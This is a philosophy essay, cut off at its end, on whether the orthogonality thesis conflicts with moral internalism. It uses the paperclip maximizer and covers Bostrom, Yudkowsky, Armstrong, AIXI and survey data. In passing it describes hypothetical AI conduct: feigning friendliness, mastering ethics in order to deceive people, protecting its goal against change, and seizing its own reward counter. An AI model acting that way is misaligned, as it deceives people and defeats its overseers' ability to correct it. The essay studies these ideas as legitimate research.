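# Must a paperclip maximizer be flawed or unintelligent? Two replies to the conflict between orthogonality and moral internalism

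## What do the two claims say, and where do they collide?

The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, so a brilliant agent might devote itself to something trivial or monstrous. People use the thesis mostly as a premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous. Moral internalism is a family of views in metaethics, the part of philosophy about what moral claims mean and whether any are true. Internalists hold that morality has a built-in connection with motivation. Many think, for instance, that a person cannot sincerely believe an act is wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it.

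Most versions of orthogonality and internalism are compatible, but one version of internalism conflicts with orthogonality. If what is right necessarily motivates every being that understands it, then a being of very great understanding should end up doing what is right, and a brilliant agent with a monstrous goal seems impossible. The usual test case is an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

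### The paperclip maximizer and the orthogonality thesis

A paperclip maximizer is a highly capable agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. The maximizer would have many instrumental goals, such as studying metallurgy, acquiring money and factories, keeping itself in working order, and behaving pleasantly towards people for as long as that helped. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) retells the standard scenario, in which the machine ends by turning the whole world, including people, into a heap of paperclips. The silly example is useful because no human shares the goal, which makes it easier to ask whether intelligence alone would rule it out.

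The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, with a possible agent at nearly every point on the plane between them. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is instrumental rationality, or skill at finding means to whatever ends one has. An agent's choice of ends therefore doesn't count against its intelligence. Besides making paperclips, his examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating decimal places of pi forever. He thinks it would be easier to give a machine a goal like these than anything like human values.

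The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions that Bostrom lists. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible in principle, not how hard it would be to build a superintelligent agent with a particular goal.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, at least one possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, because one can work out how to achieve that goal. A design that cannot pursue it doesn't refute this claim. Yudkowsky's own example of such a design is AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of an agent. It can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such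 as a reward signal, so a paperclip maximizer would need a different design.

Strong orthogonality is the further claim that the agent needs no extra defect or complication beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. Yudkowsky argues for it by supposing that aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble earning the money. We would ask how many paperclips a given plan would yield and search for plans with a high yield. We would also keep growing food, because we would need to eat to keep making paperclips.

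Let U be a function that scores outcomes, here by the number of paperclips in them, and let π be a policy, meaning a full plan of action. The intellectual work is estimating U for a given π and searching for a π whose U is high. According to strong orthogonality, an agent that wants high U for its own sake can be at least as good at achieving it as you, or a superintelligent version of you, would be if aliens paid you for it.

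Yudkowsky describes how the comparison could come out the other way. Perhaps an agent could go on wanting paperclips for their own sake only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps the same defect would make it a worse planner. A superintelligence making paperclips for pay would not need the defect and could plan better than the defective agent, so strong orthogonality would be false. He would also count it against the thesis if a paperclip maximizer found it harder than a kind agent did to make sure it kept its goal. He sets aside goals that no agent could achieve, paid or unpaid, such as making the number of apples on a table odd and even at once. He also exempts goals that dictate how the agent must think and not just what it must bring about, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

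Neither form of the orthogonality thesis is about whether paperclips are worth having. Someone can believe that paperclips are objectively worthless and still believe that an engineer could build a machine to pursue them. Yudkowsky insists on this point because readers tend to mistake orthogonality for the claim that all values are equally arbitrary.

### Internalism, externalism and realism

Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, start from an everyday expectation. When someone judges that eating meat is morally wrong, we expect her to avoid it, and if she shows no inclination to do so, we start to doubt that she meant what she said. Judgement internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it, though that motivation may be slight and may be outweighed by hunger or habit.

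Externalists deny that this connection is necessary, holding that someone can sincerely judge an act right and have no motivation to do it. As Finlay (2012) explains their position in *Metaethics*, the motivation comes only if the agent also has a relevant desire. Most people have such a desire, which would explain equally well why we expect them to be motivated to do what they judge right. Externalists often cite the amoralist, a person who applies moral words correctly but is entirely unmoved by them.

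Conditional internalists hold a position between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* lists people who are deranged, dejected or confused as cases where motivation sometimes fails. A deeply depressed man may have no motivation to look after his children, but it would be harsh to say he no longer believes he ought to. Many internalists therefore add a condition. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the general pattern in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*: necessarily, an individual who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it if she is C, where C might be "psychologically normal" or "practically rational".

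Universalist moral internalism holds that whatever is in fact right must, by definition, motivate any being that understands it, human or not. Other internalists start from the agent's judgement, which may be mistaken. If judgement internalism is true, a man who sincerely thinks that honour obliges him to fight a duel must feel some pull towards fighting, even though he is wrong about his obligations. Yudkowsky coined the name "universalist moral internalism" because he knew of no standard term, and he does not think that most modern philosophers mean this by moral internalism. He takes them to mean something closer to the view that when someone calls a thing right, part of their claim is that it motivates them.

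Moral realism is the view that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks. It is separate from everything in the last four paragraphs. A realist can be an externalist and hold that moral truths do not motivate anyone by themselves, just as the distance to the moon does not motivate someone with no plans to go there.

Externalism, with or without realism, does not conflict with orthogonality, because on an externalist view the maximizer could know every moral truth and care about none of them. Judgement internalism alone does not conflict with it either. It concerns what must be the case when an agent sincerely makes a moral judgement, and it leaves open whether a given agent makes any. A conflict arises when someone adds that a sufficiently intelligent agent would have to make moral judgements and get them right. Conditional internalism is even less of a threat, since the maximizer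 may fail to meet the condition. Nobody supposes that it is psychologically normal, and whether it must be practically rational depends on how demanding a definition of "rational" one uses. Universalist internalism is the version that threatens the maximizer, but only if there is a moral truth and the maximizer would understand it.

Judgement internalism is easily confused with the British philosopher Bernard Williams's internalism about reasons. Williams held, roughly, that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it connects with motives that she already has, or that she could reach from them by sound deliberation. His claim is about what it takes to have a reason, while judgement internalism is about what it takes to make a certain sort of judgement. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Reasons for Action" treats the two as quite different issues. Confusing them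 would reverse internalism's role in the present question, because Williams's view favours the possibility of paperclip maximizers. If he was right, and no amount of sound deliberation would lead from a love of paperclips to kindness, then the maximizer has no reason to be kind.

### The argument from moral knowledge

The general worry is older than its application to paperclips. John Danaher calls it the "motivating belief objection" in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). Some true beliefs, the objection runs, motivate whoever holds them. More intelligence brings more true beliefs. So there are goals that a superintelligent being must have, and others that it cannot have. With moral truths in the role of the motivating beliefs, the argument against the maximizer goes like this:

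1. There is a moral truth, and it does not favour turning the world into paperclips.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know this truth.
3. Knowing it gives the knower a motive to act on it.
4. That motive prevails over the agent's other motives.
5. So no sufficiently intelligent agent maximizes paperclips.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, provided they cover every possible agent and not only human beings. It contradicts even weak orthogonality. Universalist internalism supplies only the third premise. The fourth needs separate support, because something can be motivating without being irresistible. A universalist internalist can therefore keep orthogonality by rejecting any of the other three premises.

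Häggström states the premises a little differently. He was replying to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who had argued that a machine with truly general intelligence would reason about ethics as well as about means, and would therefore see what was wrong with its goal. Häggström answers that this would save us only if three claims were all true: moral realism, a "moral cognitivism" on which any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the objective morality is, and a moral internalism on which any such agent, once it has learned this, is compelled to act accordingly. He calls the three claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order.

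His "internalism" covers two lines of the numbered argument, since it includes both the claim that moral judgements motivate and the claim that this motive prevails over others. The distinction matters because, as Dung points out, many internalists take moral motivation to be defeasible, meaning that other motives can outweigh it. His "cognitivism" is also stronger than the usual kind, which holds only that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false. Someone can accept that and still doubt that anyone will ever find out which of them are true. Dung's reconstruction is tidier because it replaces cognitivism with the denial of moral scepticism, so that the moral truths are knowable and a superintelligence would know them.

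Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but does not rule it out. He also relays a picture from Stuart Armstrong that allows for a middle position. It treats an agent's final goal as a point that moves whenever the agent reflects and revises. If orthogonality is true, the point could come to rest almost anywhere, whereas the Tall Order implies that it can rest only at the goal objective morality prescribes. But there might instead be a moderate number of resting places. Reflection would then eliminate many odd goals but leave a few, and the goal of maximizing paperclips could be in either group.

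### What follows if a premise goes

If there is no moral truth, the maximizer cannot learn one that would change its goal, so this argument does not threaten orthogonality. Universalist internalism could still be a correct account of what rightness would have to be like if it existed, which is roughly J. L. Mackie's view. The other half of the first premise, that the moral truth does not favour paperclips, is hard to dispute, but it is a modest claim. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later work in which hedonistic utilitarianism is the objective morality and a superintelligence obeys it. The machine would have strong moral reasons to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. So an argument that great intelligence leads to morality does not show that it leads to our survival.

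If we drop the third premise, we get the externalist's maximizer, which knows the moral truth but has no interest in it. Dung describes a superintelligence that might be the best in the world at answering "What ought I to do?" and at writing ethics papers, but whose only motive is still to make paperclips. David Hume's theory of motivation would support this picture, since Hume thought that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, no discovery about morality could by itself give the maximizer a new aim.

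Bostrom notes this support but does not rely on it. He offers three ways orthogonality could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate on their own.

One reply is that the agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs, which denies the fourth premise. But an agent with even a faint moral motive differs slightly from the original, because paperclips are no longer, strictly, its only final goal. If its desire for paperclips always prevails, the moral motive will affect its choices only when two plans would produce equally many paperclips and one is kinder. This hardly matters for predicting what the agent will do, but it matters to someone defending the possibility of an agent with exactly one final goal. Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions, expects staunch moral realists to object instead that moral beliefs are the kind most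 likely to overwhelm everything else, whatever the agent's supposed final goals.

Another possibility, which denies the second premise, is that high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Danaher finds this the most interesting of the three and compares it with Alvin Plantinga's argument about evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to survive, and Plantinga contends that this does not guarantee minds that form true beliefs, because some false beliefs might help survival too. An agent could likewise excel at getting what it wants without having true beliefs in every domain. Plantinga's argument has many opponents, and Danaher adds that the people who build AI systems would presumably want them to form true beliefs. But Bostrom can allow that a superintelligence would have true beliefs about steel, markets and human psychology, as long as it could lack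 the moral ones.

Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires. It would then have no moral beliefs to motivate it. Danaher finds this hard to imagine, which seems reasonable. A system that chooses plans by how many paperclips they yield must contain something that functions as an estimate of the yield, and it takes some argument to show that this is not a belief. The suggestion may still be sound, since "functional analogue" is a loose expression, but it is the least developed of the three, and the argument for orthogonality doesn't depend on it.

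Bostrom later goes further and grants, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act on them. This is universalist internalism almost word for word, with realism added. He says orthogonality could still be true if an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality while lacking "some faculty required for the full comprehension of the objective moral facts", or some other faculty that belongs to rationality in a fuller sense. Such an agent would plan and predict superbly but lack the moral comprehension that would have motivated it to act differently.

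This defence of weak orthogonality works if such an agent is possible, and the burden is on the internalist to show why it is not. The defence depends largely on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as instrumental rationality alone. He chose that definition because instrumental rationality matters most for predicting what a system will do. A philosopher whose definition also requires reasonable or good ends will describe the same agent as less than fully intelligent.

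Strong orthogonality is harder to defend. If the maximizer keeps its goal only because it lacks a faculty that would have made it give that goal up, then it must differ from a kind agent in more than its goal. One can reply that the missing faculty is no complication, since a designer need only leave it out. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether the agent needs the faculty for anything else. If the faculty is separate, the maximizer loses nothing it wants, but if understanding moral facts draws on the same abilities as understanding everything else, leaving the faculty out would damage the rest of the agent's understanding.

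### How many philosophers hold the premises

Dung notes that the argument from moral knowledge rests on respectable opinions, and he cites David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. His figures are for metaethicists, the specialists in the subject. The survey's own pages, *Survey Results* and *Moral motivation*, give totals for respondents from all specialisms. The percentages below include both respondents who accept a view and those who lean towards it.

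| View | Metaethicists, from Dung | All respondents, from PhilPapers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 62.07% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% | 26.12% |
| Internalism about moral motivation | 41.18% | 41.01% |
| Externalism about moral motivation | 44.80% | 39.33% |

The specialists and the profession at large are close on realism. On motivation the specialists lean slightly towards externalism and the others slightly towards internalism. In the like-for-like comparison that PhilPapers also publishes, internalism lost ground over the preceding decade: it went from 34.91% in 2009 to 29.63% in 2020, while externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%. (These numbers are lower than those in the table because respondents who skipped the question, or who said that they did not know the issue well enough, stay in the total.)

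The argument against the maximizer requires both realism and internalism, so the table does not show that four in ten metaethicists accept its premises. If the two opinions were independent, multiplying the percentages would give about 27% who hold both. But Dung remarks in a note that being a realist clearly makes one more likely to be an externalist. This is because judgement internalism has long served as a premise for noncognitivism, the view that moral judgements are not really beliefs. If beliefs alone cannot motivate, as Hume thought, and moral judgements necessarily do, then moral judgements must be something other than beliefs. Realists who want moral judgements to be beliefs about objective facts can avoid this conclusion by rejecting either Hume's theory or internalism, and plenty reject internalism. The share who hold both views is therefore presumably below 27%, though it can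 be no lower than about 7% if the same people answered both questions.

Even that share overstates support for the argument. Bourget and Chalmers asked only "Moral motivation: internalism or externalism?", not whether what is right would move a paperclip maximizer. Those who chose internalism will include conditional internalists and people who think that other motives often outweigh moral ones. The survey shows that realism and internalism are both live positions among experts, but it gives no figure for universalist internalism, which would be small if Yudkowsky is right about how philosophers use the word "internalism".

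### Six ways out, and two meanings of "hidden flaw"

Someone who finds both claims compelling has to give something up, and Yudkowsky lists six possibilities. He describes two of them as ways of saying "No True Scotsman", the fallacy in which a man declares that no Scotsman takes sugar in his porridge and, on meeting one who does, replies that he is no true Scotsman. Naming a fallacy makes the list not quite neutral, and a defender of a thick notion of intelligence would say that she has better grounds for her definition than the man has for his. The table gives the six possibilities in Yudkowsky's order and assigns them to two replies. The hidden-flaw reply is that something is wrong with the argument for the maximizer or with the maximizer's own reasoning. The redefinition reply is that an agent with such goals does not count as intelligent, however capable it is.

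| Way out | What one gives up | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that the reasoning about the maximizer must contain a hidden flaw | Confidence in the argument that such an agent is possible | Hidden-flaw reply |
| Deny that the maximizer is truly intelligent, even if it builds Dyson spheres (vast structures that collect the energy of a star) | The use of "intelligent" for sheer capability | Redefinition reply |
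| Deny that it truly understands what is right, even if it predicts with great accuracy everything people will say about right and wrong | The use of "understand" for successful prediction | Neither, though it treats "understand" as the redefinition reply treats "intelligent" |
| Reject orthogonality, and hold that the maximizer must fall short of being an intact mind in a way that makes it less capable | Orthogonality | Hidden-flaw reply |
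| Accept nihilism: a true moral argument would have to compel everyone, and none compels the maximizer | Moral truth | Neither |
| Give up universalist internalism | The claim that what is right moves every being that understands it | Neither |

Two of the six entries in the table belong to the hidden-flaw reply, and they differ in how much they commit one to. Someone who takes the first is confident enough in universalist internalism to infer that the case for the maximizer must go wrong somewhere, but can't say where. This can be reasonable, just as people have been right to distrust a proof that 1 equals 2 before they found the division by zero. But it is only as reasonable as their confidence in universalist internalism. On the fourth entry, the flaw is a loss in the agent's ability to predict, plan or achieve things. An outside test could detect such a loss, so this version of the reply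 can be refuted.

The phrase "hidden flaw" can also mean two different things. The flaw may be in our description of the agent. We may think we have described a coherent agent when we have not, just as a schoolchild may think he has a clear idea of the largest prime number until someone shows him Euclid's proof that there is none. Then no highly intelligent paperclip maximizer could exist, and weak orthogonality is false for this goal. Alternatively, the flaw may be in the maximizer's reasoning. The agent is possible and may build its factories and Dyson spheres, but it is mistaken about what to do, like a gambler who expects the next coin toss to make up for the last five. In that case weak orthogonality stands, and only the strong form is threatened, since the agent would owe its strange goal to bad reasoning.

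Showing that our argument is flawed requires different evidence from showing that the maximizer is. A critic of the argument would have to find the step at which the description of the maximizer fails, perhaps the move from an agent paid to pursue paperclips to an unpaid one. If the flaw is instead in the maximizer, the critic would have to name a standard of reasoning that it violates. A universalist internalist would also have to show that the violation keeps it from understanding what is right, because on her view an agent that did understand would already have some motivation to do it. And if the alleged mistake never leads to a false prediction or a failed plan, it is hard to say how accusing the maximizer of bad reasoning differs from refusing to call it intelligent.

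## Is there a hidden flaw in the argument that a paperclip maximizer is possible?

The argument for the maximizer begins with Yudkowsky's imagined aliens, who pay us for paperclips. We could clearly work out how to earn the money. The disputed step is the move from people who make paperclips for pay to an agent that makes them because it wants paperclips.

### Two agents with the same forecasts

Decision theorists usually describe a goal-directed agent with the expected-utility rule. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

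EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

The sum runs over every possible outcome o, P(o | π) is the probability of that outcome if the agent follows π, and U(o) is the agent's score for the outcome. P contains all of the agent's forecasts, and U contains all of its values.

Suppose two agents must choose between two plans. Plan A has an 80% chance of producing 1,000 paperclips and a 20% chance of producing none, and it saves no lives. Plan B is certain to produce 100 paperclips and save ten lives. Both agents accept these forecasts, but one scores outcomes by paperclips and the other by lives saved.

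| Agent | Expected score of plan A | Expected score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800 | 100 | A |
| Life-saver | 0 | 10 | B |

The agents could check each other's arithmetic and find no errors. An agent that cared about both paperclips and lives, and valued a life at w paperclips, would score plan B at 100 + 10w and prefer it if w were above 70. Changing w can change which plan the agent chooses without changing any of its forecasts.

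Yudkowsky connects this with Hume's observation that "ought" statements seem to differ in kind from "is" statements. How many paperclips a plan would yield is a question of fact, and so is which plan would yield the most. Yudkowsky prefers to picture a maximizer that considers only factual questions, rather than one with a rival value system in which "more paperclips" plays the role that "better" plays for us. Picturing rival values naturally raises the question of why such an intelligent being fails to see that our values are better justified than its own. A maximizer that considers only facts doesn't disagree with us about the value of human life when it dismantles a person for atoms, because it never considers the matter. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence about which values are justified, just as a thermostat's setting is no evidence about how warm a room ought to be.

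Someone might object that the maximizer would be a poor scientist, since it has no curiosity and would rather look at paperclips than study electromagnetism. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who says this is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the maximizer does. If studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, an agent that plans as well as we do would see this and study it.

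Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, remarks that orthogonality would be trivially true of an AI whose designers wrote its utility function as a separate part of the program, because they could substitute another function. But many designs, including neural networks and human beings, have no such separate part. The rule shows that the maximizer's preferences are coherent, but not that every efficient way of building a mind lets U be chosen freely.

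### Agents that accept any goal

One can go further by describing an agent that pursues whatever goal it is given. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a formula for an ideal learner that receives observations and a numerical reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. As it observes more, it shifts weight towards the environments in which those observations were more likely, and it always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

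Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and AIXI will pursue whatever the signal rewards. AIXI's formula does not specify what earns the reward. An AIXI rewarded for making paperclips would learn to predict what people say about right and wrong if doing so helped, and would keep making paperclips.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its initial weights are badly chosen. This problem doesn't favour kind goals over others, since the weights can be bad whatever the agent is rewarded for. More seriously, no computer could run AIXI, because its formula is not computable. Computable approximations exist, but they need enormous computing resources.

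Armstrong tries to get from the ideal agent to a real one with a thought experiment. Imagine a super-agent like AIXI, with all its impossible resources, whose task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the super-agent's goal. If it succeeds, the AI it designs is a possible agent, even though the designer is not. Like Bostrom, he sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle. For anything else, he says, whoever denies orthogonality must hold that there is a goal G for which all of the following are true:

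1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being that had goal G and unlimited resources, intelligence and time would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A human society with ample resources that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
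5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, could produce a highly efficient agent that follows G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong says that the later claims all derive from the first and show how strong a claim it is. They make orthogonality look hard to deny, but they don't prove it. A critic who thinks that an efficient paperclip maximizer is impossible will expect the super-agent to fail to build one, since unlimited resources don't help with an impossible task. She can also answer the claim about human society, which Armstrong thinks is most at odds with what we know of human nature. People could obviously make paperclips on a vast scale if they had a strong enough reason, but they would be doing it for money or safety. She doubts only that an intelligent agent could want paperclips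 for their own sake. The list doesn't show that such an agent is possible, though she does have to explain why no amount of design, training or evolution could produce one.

### Would the maximizer keep its goal?

Perhaps the agent could exist for a while but would abandon its goal once it could examine and rewrite itself. Yudkowsky replies with a story in which Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered, is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would then commit murders, which would be terrible by his present values. A maximizer considering whether to make itself kind would likewise foresee fewer paperclips and decline. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces this idea to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who listed protecting one's goal from change among the subgoals that nearly any efficient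 goal-directed system would have.

The Gandhi story shows that an agent has a motive to keep its goal, but a sceptic in the comments on Yudkowsky's article points out that this doesn't show an agent with any given goal can become very capable. His example is circular preferences. If an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, a trader could charge it a penny for each swap and return it to its original fruit, again and again. Such an agent might protect its preferences as stubbornly as Gandhi does and still be too easy to exploit to become powerful.

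This is a fair limit on what stability can prove, but it does not rule out a paperclip maximizer. The maximizer always prefers more paperclips to fewer, so its preferences are never circular. The sceptic also suggests more broadly that there may be theorems showing that great intelligence restricts an agent's goals in other ways, but nobody has yet produced one that excludes the goal of maximizing paperclips.

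### Brilliant creationists and minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

The blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that the ease of imagining a paperclip maximizer, which accounts for much of the idea's appeal, proves little. We can also imagine someone who reasons superbly but believes that evolution is false, and a few clever creationists come close. Yet we would still expect a vastly more intelligent AI to accept evolution, because it could apply its general reasoning to biology. The post suggests that such an AI would also apply that reasoning to ethics and find that paperclips are not worth pursuing. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that the maximizer is supposed to master human moral philosophy to deceive us, yet never use what it has learned to question its goal. He grants that this is possible but denies "that it's trivial".

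The creationist analogy shows that being able to imagine a paperclip maximizer doesn't prove that one could exist. It is weaker as a reason to expect the maximizer to change its mind. A creationist will make wrong predictions about which fossils lie in which rocks, and he can learn from the evidence that he is wrong. Nobody has identified a prediction that the maximizer gets wrong because it wants paperclips. The analogy would be close if the maximizer acted on a belief that paperclips are worth having, since an argument might change that belief, but on Yudkowsky's description it has no such belief. This leaves open whether wanting paperclips is a failure of practical reasoning.

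There may also be a connection between intelligence and motivation that nobody has discovered. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the trivial claim that we know of no such connection from the much bolder claim that none exists. The post observes that a formula linking mass to force would also have looked wildly improbable before anyone discovered the law of gravity. That is a good reason not to be certain of orthogonality. But an undiscovered law could link intelligence to any kind of motivation, and it would help the universalist internalist only if it led from intelligence to morality without exceptions.

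A related worry is that the arguments that a paperclip maximizer is possible prove too much. If they also showed that a brilliant mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5, something would have to be wrong with them. Yudkowsky goes through his arguments one at a time to address this worry, and he concedes part of the point.

Yudkowsky's simplest argument is about the number of possible minds. If specifying a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and each is another chance for "some mind wants paperclips" to be true. The same reasoning supports "some mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5". Yudkowsky accepts this, and adds that such a mind might well be weak or hampered by other defects. So for someone who doubts orthogonality, the number of possible minds shows at most that some mind wants paperclips, not that this mind is capable.

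He makes a similar concession about one argument drawn from Hume. The argument is that every judgement that curing cancer is better than making paperclips has causes inside the judge, so a mind with different causes would judge differently. But every judgement that 2 + 2 = 4 has causes too. The parallel with arithmetic weakens if we add that no "better than" relation exists among the quarks, which is why a designer can change an agent's preferences without changing its physics. A moral realist may reply that there is no number four among the quarks either, so her opponent needs to say more about how arithmetic differs from ethics.

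The remaining arguments have no good counterpart in arithmetic. Someone who wants paperclips can be as good at science as someone who wants people to be happy, but someone who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 will order too few parts. An agent that thinks the sky is green might at first resist being reprogrammed to think it blue, as Gandhi resists the pill, but if it understands how sensors work, it has a reason to look at the sky and revise its belief. The maximizer has no reason to let a sensor reading decide whether it wants paperclips, because it wouldn't expect that to produce more of them. Theorists can also write down effective agents that accept any utility function, but nobody has a simple, effective design that lets the user choose what 2 + 2 equals. These differences are convincing because they concern what the agent can do, and false arithmetic makes an agent worse at almost everything.

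### Unlimited computing power

In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, someone called Paul objects that the only robust argument for orthogonality concerns agents with unlimited computing power, and that we can learn nothing about efficiency from such agents. Useful algorithms may work most naturally on sensory data, in which case an agent that cares about the outside world would have to spend a constant share of its resources adapting them. A large mind may also have to keep suppressing internal processes that spread at the expense of its main goal, while a mind with simpler values could let them spread.

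Either possibility would threaten strong orthogonality, though the loss might be small. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a maximizer could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with equal resources. Paul wanted the gap to shrink towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. But he also estimated that in a race between two projects whose productivity varies at random by a factor of about two, a project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. He added that if some goal is hard for efficient agents to pursue, human values seem more likely than paperclips to be that goal.

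Yudkowsky answers the objection by shifting the burden of proof. As of early 2017, he says, researchers had described agents that reason about themselves and keep their goals stable, though the computing time those agents needed was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. Someone who thinks every AI will end up valuing all sapient life must hold that engineers could make such a design efficient at answering "Which policies protect all sapient life?" but never at answering "Which policies lead to the most paperclips?" That position is awkward to defend, since paperclips are presumably easier to count than protected lives. Yudkowsky's argument does not answer a critic like Paul, who suspects that both questions would take a lot of computation.

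In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the philosopher Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that pursuing a single goal would take a great deal of computation because of the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible games, and the real world is far less tidy than chess. Living things cope, he thinks, because many separate values direct their attention to what matters, and large language models cope because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn from. In his view, an agent that let a single utility function decide everything would lose this guidance and could not even list the obstacles to its paperclip production, which would include rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

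No agent can examine every possibility, so the argument rules out any maximizer that tries to. But Heylighen also needs the filters to be values that the agent holds for their own sake, and this part of the argument is weaker. A chess program that aims only to win can use the rule that it should keep its queen, and it will break the rule when a sacrifice wins the game. Heylighen replies that such rules of thumb depend on their subject and don't obviously carry over to new situations. But people paid by aliens would also have to decide which obstacles to worry about, and they could do so without valuing rust prevention for its own sake.

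Even if Heylighen is right that capable minds need many values, his argument does not show that those values are good or that every intelligent agent would be moral. Evolution shaped the values he describes to promote survival and reproduction. He says language models answer ethically by default because they learned from writers who mostly observe ethical norms. A model trained on writers with different values would presumably learn those values instead.

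### Is a reward signal a goal?

AIXI is also weak as evidence for a paperclip maximizer because it pursues reward, not paperclips. If engineers connected the reward to a counter on a production line, AIXI might get the most reward by seizing the counter and running it up. Armstrong's informal test is that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that test, AIXI's goal is high reward, and paperclips are only a means that it would drop if it found an easier way to get reward.

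Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remove part of the difficulty. They replace the reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and prove that a best policy exists whenever the function is continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future make hardly any difference to the score. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can claim a prize once, at any time step t, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t. Claiming it at step 2 earns 1/2 and at step 100 earns 99/100, so waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing. This limits the goals an ideal agent can have, but the same limit would apply if the prize were human happiness.

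Their agent still judges its success by a record of what it did and observed. To make it care about real paperclips, someone would have to write a function that could tell, from that record alone, whether the paperclips were real or the camera feed was doctored. Armstrong's other ideal agent doesn't have this problem. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that computes its future and advises an obedient agent within it. The supercomputer could count the paperclips in each predicted future directly, although no such machine could exist.

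So a critic can fairly say that AIXI does not show that an agent could want paperclips rather than just a signal. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to a stronger claim, that powerful agents with limited computing power may be able to keep only certain goals stable, such as goals about their own sensory data. That would rule out a true paperclip maximizer, but it might also rule out agents devoted to human welfare. The remaining agents would be devoted to their own reward signals, and they need not care about morality either.

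People also disagree about what reward does to the systems that engineers train. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes several views. On one, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the system but never becomes its target, and some people think the result could be an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The disagreement is about which goals training is likely to produce, and all of these views are compatible with weak orthogonality.

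### Recent attacks on strong orthogonality

The most developed recent criticism, Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), accepts that strange minds are possible but denies that goals and intelligence are fully independent. Taylor argues that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. She calls this relation oblique because it falls between orthogonality, where values are independent of intelligence, and convergence, where all intelligent agents end up with the same values.

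One of her arguments is that intelligence changes an agent's ontology, its picture of what exists. We describe our goals in terms of things we believe exist, and a better physics may not contain them. A paperclip, for example, is hard to define in terms of quantum fields. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article asks what a maximizer would do once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. It would have to decide whether a charged plate counts as a paperclip, and its old goal might not settle the question.

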